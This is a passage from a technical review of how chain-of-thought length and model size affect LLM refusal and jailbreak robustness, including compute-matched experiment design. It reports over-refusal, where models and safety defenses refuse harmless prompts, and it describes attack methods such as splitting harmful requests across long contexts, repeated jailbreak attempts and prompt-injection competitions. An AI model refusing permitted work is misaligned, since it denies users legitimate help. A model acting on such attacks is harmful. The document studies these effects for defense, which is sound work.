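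The best evidence for that belief comes from requests whose harm isn't stated in one place. In *Is Reasoning Capability Enough for Safety in Long-Context Language Models?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) split each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench into pieces that a model had to combine to see what it was helping with. In some tests they placed the pieces inside a long, unrelated text. They ran OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at its three effort settings. A later version, *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, adds results for gpt-oss-20b at one text length.

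| Model and added text | Safe responses, low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, none | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| gpt-oss-120b, 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |
| gpt-oss-20b, 16,000 tokens | 7% | 60% | 76% |

Raising the effort setting of a single model produces large gains, especially in long texts. The last row uses a different text length from the other two, so it can't be used to compare the two models. With no added text, medium and high effort for gpt-oss-120b differ by about three responses in 300, too few to distinguish from chance.

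A judge model scored each response from 1 to 5, and Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if it scored 5, meaning it fully complied with the harmful request. A response with some prohibited content could score 4 and still count as safe, so these safety rates are higher than the refusal rates would be.

Fu and colleagues also give overall averages for gpt-oss-120b of 27.0%, 64.6% and 80.4% at the three effort levels. These can't be averages over the study's three main text lengths (none, 16,000 and 64,000 tokens), because the low-effort rates of 72% and 12% alone would make that average at least 28%. They may include other lengths, so the figures for a single length are easier to interpret.

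In the same averages, the model wrote about 220 thinking tokens at medium effort and 599 at high effort, and the reported gain per token implies about 50 at low effort. Safe responses rose by about 22 percentage points per 100 tokens between low and medium effort, but by only 4 points per 100 tokens between medium and high. In the example pair, the large model's 500 tokens would be near the top of this range, and the small model's 4,000 would be far beyond it. The study therefore gives no reason to expect the small model's extra 3,500 tokens to make its responses much safer.

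Fu and colleagues say that high effort takes a lot of compute because it uses so many more thinking tokens. But if the average lengths also hold for a 64,000-token text, moving from low to high effort adds less than 1% to the total tokens the model has to process.

The form of the request also mattered at low effort, where gpt-oss-120b gave safe responses to 31% of the requests that needed one simple combination of pieces, but to only 21% of those that needed an unstated intermediate conclusion. At high effort, both rates were about 80%. Fu and colleagues suggest that solving the harder requests takes up most of a short chain of thought, leaving little room to notice that the result is harmful.

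A model could make the same gains by becoming more cautious about everything. Fu and colleagues partly tested for this by giving gpt-oss-120b, at its default setting, harmless tasks on similar subjects, divided in the same way. It completed 95–100% of them. The default setting's safety results match those for medium effort, so the improvement from low to medium effort doesn't come from refusing every request of this form. They report no such test at high effort, so over-refusal could still account for part of the rise from 40% to 63% in the longest texts.

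### The case against

Ri and colleagues argue that reasoning models deliberate much less about safety than their chains of thought suggest. They support this with a prediction test and several experiments that shorten, extend or remove the thinking.

#### Predicting the outcome from the first token

Each layer of a model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state. Ri and colleagues took the final layer's hidden state at the first thinking token, before the model had written any reasoning. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from those numbers whether the final answer would be a refusal, and tested it on prompts left out of its training.

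The probe's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher refusal score to a randomly chosen prompt that the model later refused than to one it later answered. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On yes-or-no predictions, the probe's balanced accuracy, which weights refusals and compliances equally, was 76–88%. A control that used only the text of the first token did little better than guessing, so the predictive information was in the hidden state. This signal was weak through most of the prompt and rose sharply near the end.

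Five more models showed a related pattern. The hidden states of refusals and compliances were far apart at the first thinking token, closer together in the middle of the chain, and far apart again at the end. They included Qwen3-32B, a version of Phi-4-Reasoning with additional RL, and two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the pattern isn't limited to the smallest models or to one method of training models to reason.

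#### Cutting the chain short

In the truncation test, Ri and colleagues sampled eight chains of thought for each prompt and cut each one after 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of its length. From each cut they sampled eight final answers. If q is the share of those answers that refuse, the disagreement between them is

4q(1 − q)

which is 0 when all eight agree and 1 when they split evenly. Fair coin flips would average 0.875 with eight answers. The models averaged less than 0.2 after only a fifth of the chain, roughly what they would score if 19 answers in 20 agreed, and the figure fell further as the chain grew.

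Ri and colleagues conclude that later thinking seldom changes the outcome. The disagreement score alone doesn't establish that, because it compares answers from the same cutoff point with one another, not with answers from the complete chain. A model that always refused after 20% of its thinking and always complied after 100% would score zero at both points. Ruling this out requires their other tests.

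Ri and colleagues looked for changes of stance within the chain of thought by having three commercial models label each sentence as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Only 15–34% of chains switched sides at least once. For each switch, they sampled 100 final answers from just before it and 100 from just after it. Between 71% and 92% of the switches had no statistically significant effect on the refusal rate, and about three-quarters came when at least 95% of the sampled answers already agreed. The switches that had an effect usually moved the answers in the direction the text suggested, so the models did sometimes deliberate.

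#### Removing the thinking or forcing more of it

Turning thinking on left the outcome unchanged for 70–97% of prompts. The majority of 32 answers decided the outcome for each prompt in each mode. Where outcomes changed, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with thinking on, for both harmful and harmless prompts. But gpt-oss-20b refused more of both, so no model improved at both refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

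A change on up to 30% of prompts is large enough to matter. Thinking had a clear effect on what some of these models refused, but mostly by making them either more cautious or less cautious in general.

To test longer thinking, the team blocked the marker that normally ends a model's chain of thought, forcing the model to continue. This had little further effect on either error rate. Chains extended this way may differ from those of a model trained to use a larger budget, but the method is close to what an operator does when imposing a minimum length on an existing model.

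Adding safety reasoning to the chain may not help a model tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Three of the defenses they tested insert reminders or safety checks while the model thinks. In Phi-4-Reasoning, each cut compliance with harmful prompts from 47% to about 32–33% but raised refusal of harmless ones from 38.5% to over 70%. J fell from 0.14 to slightly below zero, so the model's refusals became no better than random on these prompts. They also tested six training methods, and none of the nine defenses lowered both error rates on any of the four models.

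Some trade-offs were favorable, however. Training Qwen3-8B with the ThinkSafe method cut its compliance with harmful prompts by 56 points and increased over-refusal by 39, which raised J from 0.07 to 0.25. That could reflect better judgment or a move away from an extreme starting point, and the two rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

#### What a probe doesn't prove

An early signal can predict an outcome without causing it. A probe might estimate a mathematics problem's difficulty from a model's first hidden state, and so predict whether the final answer will be right, even though the model still needs to reason through the problem to reach that answer. In a safety test, the first hidden state may similarly record how harmful a prompt looks. If careful thinking usually confirmed what the first hidden state indicated, the probe would predict refusals just as well as if the thinking had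 no effect.

Ri and colleagues didn't run a causal test, which would involve changing the hidden state at the first token and checking whether the refusal changed too. Their truncation, stance and on-off tests change the thinking instead, and are better evidence about what it contributes. Together, the results support the claim that the outcome is usually predictable early and often stays the same when thinking is removed. They don't show that the outcome is fixed by the first token, and the probe, with a balanced accuracy of 76–88%, still gets many outcomes wrong.

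Ri and colleagues also cite research on ordinary reasoning problems, where probes could often predict the final answer to easy questions from early hidden states but did much worse on hard ones. If safety judgments work the same way, a probe should do worse on requests whose harm the model has to piece together, but Ri and colleagues' prompts didn't isolate such requests.

### When less thinking means more refusals

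In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found models that seemed to lose a refusal at the very end of their thinking. They trained a probe to score refusal, using 256 examples of refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to ordinary ones, then applied it to every position in the chain of thought. In several poorly aligned reasoning models, the refusal score rose as the model thought, stayed high, then fell sharply at the fixed tokens that close the chain. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

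When Yin and colleagues cut the chain short and forced an answer, the drop shrank and the models refused more often. This agrees with Ri and colleagues' results for the three models in which thinking increased compliance, and with the earlier capped-chain experiment, in which attack success fell as the limit tightened.

Yin and colleagues also measured how much each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) raised or lowered the refusal score at the drop. A small set, mostly in the deeper layers, lowered it. Switching off 3% of these heads cut harmful responses to below 10%. Two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models in the study had originally given harmful responses to 19–38% of prompts on the same benchmarks. This intervention shows that the heads influence refusal, which a probe alone couldn't show.

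But it doesn't show that the altered models got better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, because Yin and colleagues didn't report refusals of harmless requests. Switching off heads that suppress refusal could easily increase those too. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on 700 examples chosen for the size of the drop. This reduced harmful responses to 3–6% and changed scores on two knowledge and reasoning tests by no more than about a point, but those tests wouldn't detect over-refusal either.

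The two probing studies trained their probes on different things, which may explain why one finds the outcome predictable at the start and the other finds it changing at the end. Yin and colleagues trained theirs to separate refusals of openly harmful requests from answers to ordinary chat, so a high score partway through the chain may mean only that the model has recognized a harmful topic. Ri and colleagues trained theirs on the eventual outcome for difficult prompts, both harmful and harmless. A model that recognized harm from the start but was likely to comply anyway could produce both results.

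### Commercial models with thinking on and off

These probing studies used open models of moderate size. *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, published in August 2026, made a simpler comparison that included two commercial models. It gave 200 harmful prompts to four models, with thinking on and off, and counted non-compliance, meaning any response that didn't deliver what the user asked for.

| Model | Non-compliance, thinking off | Thinking on |
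|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.5% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.3 | 87.5% | 88.5% |

The largest change, 1.5 percentage points, is a net difference of three prompts. It could hide changes that cancel out, since the table would look the same if thinking turned 20 refusals into answers and 17 answers into refusals. Each model was given each prompt only once in each mode, so the comparison could also miss a real effect of a few points. But it can rule out effects as large as those Fu and colleagues found with divided requests.

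Thinking sometimes changed how a model explained its refusals more than whether it refused. In Qwen3-32B, the share of refusals that gave no reason fell from 18% to 9%, and the share that gave an ethical reason rose from 75% to 83%. The other three models showed no consistent shift of this kind. The study used no harmless prompts, so it can't show whether thinking affected over-refusal.

### Obvious, hidden and ambiguous harm

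The type of request explains much of the disagreement, although none of these studies measured both error rates for all the types at several thinking lengths.

A model needs little thinking to refuse an obviously harmful request. Fu and colleagues also tested the AdvBench requests whole, and gpt-oss-120b gave safe responses to 98–100% of them at its default effort, even when they were placed inside a 64,000-token text. More thinking can hardly make responses to such requests safer, but it can still make them less safe in a model like those Yin and colleagues studied, where the refusal weakens near the end of the chain of thought.

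Thinking can help most when the model has to work out the harm for itself, because it can't refuse what it hasn't understood. At higher effort, gpt-oss-120b more often stated the harmful purpose in its chain of thought and then refused. But understanding a task doesn't guarantee a safe response. Google's Gemini-3-Flash completed at least 95% of the harmless tasks that were split into pieces, but gave safe responses to as few as 2% of the harmful ones in long texts. It could evidently assemble the pieces, but it usually failed to respond safely to the harmful tasks in those texts.

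This result may depend on the model family. Fu and colleagues varied effort only in the gpt-oss models, and gpt-oss-20b was the only model in which Ri and colleagues found that thinking increased refusals. The same experiment on Qwen3-8B, which tended to comply more when it thought, could give a different result.

When a request is ambiguous, a model that thinks longer still has no clear rule to apply. Zaremba and colleagues and Wu and colleagues gave this explanation for their flat results on misuse requests, described in the previous section. Many of the harmless prompts that Ri and colleagues used were also ambiguous, since researchers had designed them to look harmful. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, non-compliance also varied far more with the subject of the request than with thinking. Across all 16 models in the study, it was 95% for violent crimes but 47% for specialized advice, where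 the line between help and harm is harder to draw. On ambiguous requests, longer thinking may make a model more permissive or more cautious, depending on how its developer trained it, without making it better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

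## Model size and the attacker's compute

Most of the tests described so far gave the attacker the same prompts or the same number of attempts against every model. The same two models can rank differently when attackers are made equal in another way. A study that gives two defenders equal compute is therefore incomplete unless it also gives their attackers equal compute.

### Ways to equate attackers

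Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts against the small example model. The table shows how many attempts against the large one would count as equal under three rules. In the first case, each model thinks at its usual length, so an attempt takes 3.2 × 10¹³ FLOPs on either model. In the second, an attempt takes the same number of tokens on both, as in many automated attacks on models that don't think.

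| Held equal | Attempts on the large model, usual thinking lengths | Attempts on the large model, same tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 100 | 100 |
| FLOPs used to run the target | 100 | 12.5 |
| Fraction of the target's pretraining compute | 800 | 100 |

If each attempt independently succeeds 2% of the time against the small model and 1% against the large one, an attacker who makes 100 attempts on each has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once against the small model and 63% against the large one. If the attacker instead spends the same fraction of each model's pretraining compute, and both models think for their usual lengths, 100 attempts on the small model would correspond to 800 on the large one. The chance of success against the large model would then be 99.97%, so the small model would look safer.

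An attacker's budget is best measured in attempts when the target is a hosted service that can block suspicious accounts, and in FLOPs when the attacker runs a copy of the model. Measuring it as a fraction of the target's pretraining compute is useful for comparing trends across model sizes, but a real attacker's budget doesn't grow because a developer trained the target for longer. A FLOP count should also include the attacker's own tools. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that attacks with equal numbers of responses can use different amounts of compute for helper models and gradient calculations.

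In their experiments, which of two attacks did better depended on how many responses each could generate. Against one 7-billion-parameter model, an attack that could generate up to 25 responses per request beat a single-response attack by 32 percentage points. When both could generate five, the first attack trailed by 50 points. Lowering its limit also reduced its separate searches from five to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.

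Human attackers are often limited by time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart, the later of which took experts 40 times as long to jailbreak for biological misuse.

Attackers also differ in skill. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, used language models as attackers in more than 600 attacker–target pairs. Attack success depended on the gap between the two models' scores on a general knowledge test, and fell sharply once the target scored higher than the attacker. A fixed attacker model may therefore be strong against a 4-billion-parameter target and weak against a 32-billion-parameter one. Choosing a different attacker for each target to equalize the gap would remove this advantage of the larger model. If both models face the same attackers in use,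 the advantage is real, and it is better to test both against the strongest attacker available.

### Robustness and size without long thinking

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran one of the broadest studies of model size, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*. They tested Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on six classification tasks, including detecting spam, judging film reviews and choosing the less harmful of two conversations. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of these tasks, and also measured whether the instruction-tuned versions refused harmful requests.

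The classifiers output only a label, and the instruction-tuned models weren't trained with reasoning RL, so none of these are long-thinking models. The study therefore examines size without the extra thinking that the small example model gets.

The researchers used three automated attacks and scored them only on examples that the model had classified correctly before the attack, so that inability to do the task wouldn't count as a lack of robustness. Larger classifiers weren't reliably more robust. On film reviews, a gradient-based attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no clear difference on a task that involved comparing the lengths of two words.

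On the refusal task, robustness did rise steadily with size. Howe and colleagues think this is because the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models had received safety training, and larger models learn more from each safety example. Comparing these models with the classifiers doesn't isolate the effect of safety training, since the two groups also differed in their other training and in their task.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a smaller comparison of text-scoring models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The 3-billion-parameter version was generally the most robust, and one class of attack succeeded more often as size increased.

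Howe and colleagues' results also depended on how they measured the attacker's budget. Qwen2.5 models of different sizes look about equally robust when the budget is measured in attack iterations, because they withstood similar numbers of them. Measured in FLOPs, the larger models always took more compute to attack, because every iteration runs the target model. For their main plots, the researchers divided attack compute by pretraining compute. All the Pythia models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so an equal fraction means an equal number of iterations. For Qwen2.5, they had to estimate the training tokens and assumed 18 trillion for the smallest model but 10.5 trillion for the others, so the same number of iterations is a smaller fraction for the smallest model.

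#### Adversarial training and the attacker's advantage

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers on successful attacks, in rounds of 1,000 examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut attack success from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds but used more FLOPs, because each round took more compute. A model eight times larger would save compute only if it needed less than an eighth as many examples.

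Larger models kept any advantage they started with, but adversarial training didn't widen it. They generalized better to a moderately different form of attack, but no model size was reliably robust to one that differed more. Small models gained more when the researchers trained on a weak attack and tested with a strong one.

To compare attack with defense, the team estimated the attack compute A needed for a 2% success rate after adversarial training with compute D. On logarithmic axes, the trend for each model size is a line:

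log A = b × log D + c

The slope b was below 1 at every size studied. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's compute would multiply the attack compute needed by only 1.4. If the attacker also doubled their compute, they would succeed more than 2% of the time. The slope describes how the two amounts of compute grow, so it doesn't by itself show which is larger today.

Increasing model size might reverse this advantage because larger models' lines were higher and further to the left. A developer who increases model size and adversarial training together moves from one line to the next, and that path could have a slope above 1. Howe and colleagues present this as a possibility if the trend continues. The horizontal axis measures only adversarial training compute, so the comparison omits the compute for pretraining a larger model and serving it to every user. The slopes were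 also less favorable to the defender when the attacks differed from those used in training.

### How many attempts extra thinking is worth

The pass@k formula used earlier for mathematics, 1 − (1 − p)^k, also gives an attacker's chance of at least one success in k independent attempts that each succeed with probability p. Setting it to one half gives the number of attempts needed for an even chance:

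k₅₀ = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.69 / p

Cutting p from 2% to 1% raises this from about 34 attempts to 69. The same formula can measure how much attacker effort each doubling of thinking buys. If p(T) is the success rate when the model thinks for T tokens, then

effort multiplier = k₅₀(2T) / k₅₀(T) ≈ p(T) / p(2T)

A multiplier of 2 means an attacker needs twice as many attempts after the model's thinking doubles. At 1, the attacker needs the same number of attempts as before, and below 1, the attacker needs fewer.

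Suppose p falls from 2% at 500 tokens to 1% at 4,000. Thinking has doubled three times, so the average multiplier per doubling is the cube root of 2, or 1.26. The defender uses eight times as many tokens on every answer, including answers to harmless requests, to double the number of attempts an attacker needs. If the attacker had to pay for the model's thinking, the tokens needed for an even chance of success would rise from about 17,000 to 276,000, a factor of 16. But an attacker running an open model can choose a shorter thinking budget, and in a prompt injection the victim normally pays. In these cases, attempts measure the added protection better than tokens do.

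OpenAI's human red-teamers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest thinking level as at the lowest. This result can't be converted into an effort multiplier per doubling without token counts for each level.

#### When attempts are correlated

Real attack results often differ from the formula's predictions. The Decoder gives results from a Gray Swan prompt-injection test for Claude Opus 4.5, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives them for GPT-5.6 Sol. The computer-use figures for Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, which VentureBeat also reports, are repeated from earlier. The last column shows the formula's prediction based on the single-attempt rate.

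| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% in 15 | 38% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | over 99.99% |

An average success rate can combine scenarios that fail easily with others that almost never fail. After a few failed attempts, the attacker is more likely to be facing one of the resistant scenarios, so another attempt has less than the average chance. The overall success rate is then

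1 − average of (1 − pᵢ)^k

where pᵢ is the success rate for scenario i. When the pᵢ differ, this is always lower than the formula gives for their average if k is greater than 1.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data on 159 harmful prompts. For each prompt, success over repeated attempts followed the formula for independent attempts. The average success rate across prompts approached 100% much more slowly, because a small share of prompts had extremely low success rates. The exception was Llama 3 8B, where attacks eventually succeeded on every prompt and the average success rate rose faster than for the other models.

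The spread of success rates across requests can reverse which model ranks as more vulnerable. Suppose attacks on model A succeed 1% of the time on every request, while attacks on model B succeed 40% of the time on one request in twenty and never on the rest. On a single attempt, the average success rate is 2% for B, twice that for A. After 100 attempts per request, however, attackers will have succeeded on about 63% of requests to A and 5% of requests to B. An effort multiplier based on average success rates would not reflect this reversal.

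In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that the spread can change while the average stays almost the same. They varied temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, in two Llama 2 models. Single-attempt success stayed around 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature. Longer thinking could change the spread in a similar way, so a flat single-attempt rate doesn't prove that thinking has no effect on a persistent attacker's chance of success.

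Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure may raise p from one attempt to the next, and the independent formula will then predict too few successes.

Many attempts also give a judge more chances to make a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Their language-model judge found no successes with one response per request, but a 50% success rate with 100. Some outputs were incoherent or unrelated to the request. If a judge has a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each response and reads 100 responses per request, it will report a success on about 39% of requests even if none of the responses is harmful.

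### Reasoning models of different sizes

Evidence from models that can think at length is more limited, but it doesn't show a simple benefit from size. *SafeRBench* (2025) compared Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Thinking increased risk in the 0.6-billion-parameter model, reduced it in mid-sized models and increased it again in the 235-billion-parameter model. The largest model has only 22 billion active parameters, so it uses less compute per token than the dense 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Its increased risk with thinking may therefore come from architecture or training instead of size.

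*PromptArmor* (2025) tested how well Qwen3 models detect injected instructions. Size mattered more than whether thinking was on. The 32-billion-parameter model made almost no errors in either mode, while the 0.6-billion-parameter model had a severe trade-off between security and usefulness that thinking couldn't resolve. This supports using the larger model to screen inputs, but detecting an attack as a dedicated task is different from resisting one while doing other work.

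The trend can also depend on where the harmful text appears. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that larger models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were more robust when the harmful text was in the user's input, but the smallest were the most robust when it was in the model's own chain of thought. A test with only one of these attack classes would miss this difference.

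Some tests are too easy to distinguish larger models from smaller ones. In *aiXamine* (2026), four Qwen3.5 models with 4 to 122 billion total parameters scored between 98.6 and 99.2 out of 100 on jailbreak robustness. Scores this close to the maximum can't show whether the larger models would withstand many more attempts or a stronger attacker.

Comparisons across developers find little relationship between model size and robustness to attack. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) reports a rank correlation of −0.12 between parameter count and attack success in ten frontier models. With only ten models, a correlation must reach about 0.65 in either direction to be statistically significant, so a moderate effect of size remains possible. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) tested 22 agents in a public competition and also found limited correlation between robustness and size,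 capability or inference compute. On a benchmark built from the successful attacks, models violated their rules in 20–60% of scenarios after one attempt and in nearly all of them after 10 to 100, so many of the initial differences between models had disappeared by the hundredth attempt.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which attack success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models, again with only a weak link to capability. The organizers turned thinking off for most models, so the results provide little evidence about long chains of thought.

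Davies (2025) similarly reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that capability explains only about 10% of the variation in jailbreak resistance, and attributes the improvements to engineering effort. In contrast, Panfilov and colleagues found that capability explained 83% of the variation in target vulnerability after excluding four unusually robust early Llama models. Their attackers were language models of limited ability, which more capable targets could outmatch. Expert humans might still break those targets, and the excluded models show how much safety training can outweigh capability.

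Two tests of GPT-5.6 show that a ranking can depend on the attacker. The model comes in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol is the most capable, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed their sizes. Schneier on Security quotes results from Anthropic's system card in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against Sol, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports the opposite order in OpenAI's own indirect-injection test, with average success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. The gaps in OpenAI's test are small, but a study that used only one of these attackers could reach the wrong conclusion about the other.

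## Designing a compute-matched safety comparison across model sizes

Under the 2N rule, an answer from a model of size N with thinking length T takes 2NT FLOPs. A study that changes model size at equal compute therefore has to change thinking length too, so any difference in safety mixes the effects of both.

### What an equal-compute comparison measures

Suppose a safety score S, such as the percentage of attacks a model resists, changes by b points when model size doubles and by c points when thinking length doubles:

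S = a + b × log₂N + c × log₂T

Taking logarithms of C = 2NT gives

log₂C = 1 + log₂N + log₂T

At fixed compute C, doubling model size requires halving thinking length. The larger size adds b and the shorter thinking subtracts c, so each doubling has a net effect of b − c.

The move from the small example model to the large one is three doublings of size and three halvings of length. If each doubling of size adds 2 points, the result depends on c as follows:

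| Effect of doubling the thinking (c) | Large model's lead at equal length, 3b | Large model's lead at equal compute, 3(b − c) |
|---|---|---|
| +3 points | +6 | −3 |
| None | +6 | +6 |
| −1 point | +6 | +9 |

In the first row, the larger model looks less safe even though size improves safety. In the last row, the comparison overstates the benefit of size by half. If b and c were equal, size would seem to have no effect. The value b − c is still right for an operator who wants to know which model is safer at a given inference compute, but it can't show whether size itself improves safety.

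Experiments have found positive, negative and zero values of c. QwQ-32B resisted prompt injection better with longer thinking, and Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every budget Wu and colleagues tried. In three of the four models Ri and colleagues tested, longer thinking tended to increase compliance with harmful prompts.

Statistical adjustment can't solve the problem. In a regression with size, length and compute as separate predictors, any two determine the third, so many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well. The data must include models of different sizes at the same length, and the same model at different lengths.

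*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* notes that, for a fixed model, replacing token counts with FLOPs only rescales the axis. The scaling factor differs between models of different sizes. On a logarithmic axis, switching from tokens to FLOPs moves the 32-billion-parameter model's curve three doublings further right than the 4-billion-parameter model's. If safety rises with thinking, that shift lowers the large model's curve relative to the small model's at any given compute.

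#### Attention, prompts and interactions

Each doubling of model size halves the matched output length only under the 2N rule. With attention included, 16,000 tokens from the small model match about 3,000 from the large one, so three doublings of size correspond to only 2.4 halvings of length, and the comparison measures 3b − 2.4c. An uncached prompt has the opposite effect, increasing the number of halvings. With a 1,000-token prompt and attention included, 8,200 tokens from the small model match 500 from the large one, and the comparison measures about 3b − 4c. Two studies of the same models could therefore report different effects "at equal compute" because one used longer prompts.

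The effect of thinking may also depend on model size. Adding a term d × log₂N × log₂T to the formula makes the equal-compute line curve, with its slope falling by 2d at each doubling of size. If d is 0.5, the score might rise by 1 point from 4 to 8 billion parameters, stay level to 16 billion and fall by 1 point to 32 billion. A study that compared only the 4 and 32 billion parameter models would then find no difference and miss the higher scores between them.

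*SafeRBench* found mixed effects of thinking across Qwen3 sizes, which is some evidence that the effect of thinking depends on model size. McDonald and colleagues found larger gains in models that were already robust, so the effect may also depend on safety training. If the larger models in a comparison had received more safety training, the comparison would confound the effects of size and safety training.

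### Assigned budgets and realized tokens

Refusals are often short because they leave the model little to work out. Thinking length therefore depends partly on whether the model refuses, which is what the study is trying to measure. Suppose the example models each refuse half of all prompts at any budget, using 500 tokens for a refusal and 4,000 for any other answer. If a researcher equalized compute by selecting the small model's 4,000-token responses and the large model's 500-token responses, the small model would appear never to refuse and the large model would appear always to refuse.

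A safety study can run every prompt at every budget and compare all responses under one budget with all responses under another, regardless of how long each response was. Medical trials usually take a similar approach when patients don't take the treatment they were given, comparing patients by the treatment they were assigned.

An assigned budget is useful only if it changes what the model writes. Ri and colleagues capped thinking at 16,384 tokens, but at most 0.88% of the unmodified models' responses reached the cap, so doubling it would have changed almost none of them. Researchers therefore need the actual token counts to check that the assignment worked and to calculate the average compute for each budget.

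To match two models on compute, a researcher can tune their budgets on a separate set of prompts until their average FLOPs agree, then keep those settings for the safety test. If one model uses less compute on the test because it refuses quickly, the study should report the difference. Adjusting the budget afterwards to remove the difference would make the budget depend on the model's refusals, which tuning on separate prompts is meant to avoid.

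### Ways to control thinking length

Natural stopping, in which the model ends its own chain of thought, is closest to ordinary use. But it gives only one average length per model, so it can't separate b from c. It works best as a reference point.

Effort settings produce reasoning chains of several lengths, and the responses are realistic because developers train models to follow these settings. In one test from *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, gpt-oss-20b's average chain grew from 311 characters at low effort to 3,884 at high effort. The same paper warns that effort may affect more than length, including how a model corrects itself, the style of its responses and whether it applies its safety policy. "High" effort can also mean different lengths in models of different sizes.

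Truncation controls length more directly. *Exploring Efficiency Frontiers of Thinking Budget in Medical Reasoning* (2025) generated each model's complete chain before cutting it to the budget, so all the text came from the model under test. But the model wasn't given the limit when it generated the chain, and the cut may come before the chain addresses whether the request is harmful. Ri and colleagues cut chains at fixed fractions of their natural length, so compute again depends on whether the model refuses or complies. A 20% cut leaves 60 tokens of a 300-token chain that ends in refusal, but 600 tokens of a 3,000-token chain that ends in compliance.

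Wu and colleagues extended reasoning by inserting the word "Wait" when a model was about to stop early. That word may encourage the model to reconsider, so some of the gain could come from the wording rather than the extra compute. Ri and colleagues avoided this by blocking the end marker, but a model that has finished reasoning may then only repeat itself. One control would be to insert the same word into a chain without increasing its total length.

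Researchers can also train a model to follow a token budget. In *Evaluating the Safety and Skill Reasoning of Large Reasoning Models*, Balaji, Chen and colleagues (2025) told the model in each training prompt to think for a given number of tokens, and used a reward that combined safety with a penalty for missing the target length. This gives finer control than an effort setting, but the training changes the model whose safety is being tested.

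For a new set of models of different sizes, trained control or effort settings are probably the best main method of controlling thinking length, with truncation as a check. If c had the same sign under both methods, the choice of method would be a less likely explanation for the result.

### The design, step by step

#### Train the ladder

The comparison should include at least four model sizes, because two can't show whether the trend is curved. The models should share an architecture family, pretraining text, safety data and RL recipe. The researcher should log pretraining tokens, rollout tokens generated, rollout tokens used for updates, update steps and RL FLOPs.

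Researchers should compare checkpoints of the models at equal RL steps and also at equal RL FLOPs. In the earlier example, the large model has eight times the parameters but writes rollouts half as long, so each of its steps takes four times the FLOPs. The small model's 25,000 steps therefore use as much compute as 6,250 steps of the large model. A single 25,000-step run of the large model can provide both of its checkpoints if researchers save it at step 6,250 and again at the end.

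This saving depends on the training schedule. Tan and colleagues sorted their problems from easy to hard. An early checkpoint from such a run would have been trained on only the easier problems, while the small model would have been trained on all of them. Shuffling the problems avoids this. A constant learning rate also helps, because a checkpoint taken while the rate is still decaying isn't equivalent to a finished run.

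The problems should also be informative at every model size. That may leave a small set, but Tan and colleagues found that, with the total amount of training data fixed, they could use each problem up to 25 times without a noticeable drop in performance. They saw overfitting when they used each problem 100 times.

All models should run at the same numerical precision during testing. Balaji and colleagues found that storing parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 cut the share of safe responses from 40% to 10% at a 512-token budget, while 8-bit storage reduced it by only 3–7%. A researcher who compressed only the largest model to fit it on the available chips could mistake the effect of precision for an effect of size.

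#### Test a grid of sizes and budgets

If sizes and budgets both increase by doubling, the grid contains equal-compute comparisons along its diagonals. The table gives inference compute per answer in units of 10¹² FLOPs, by the 2N rule:

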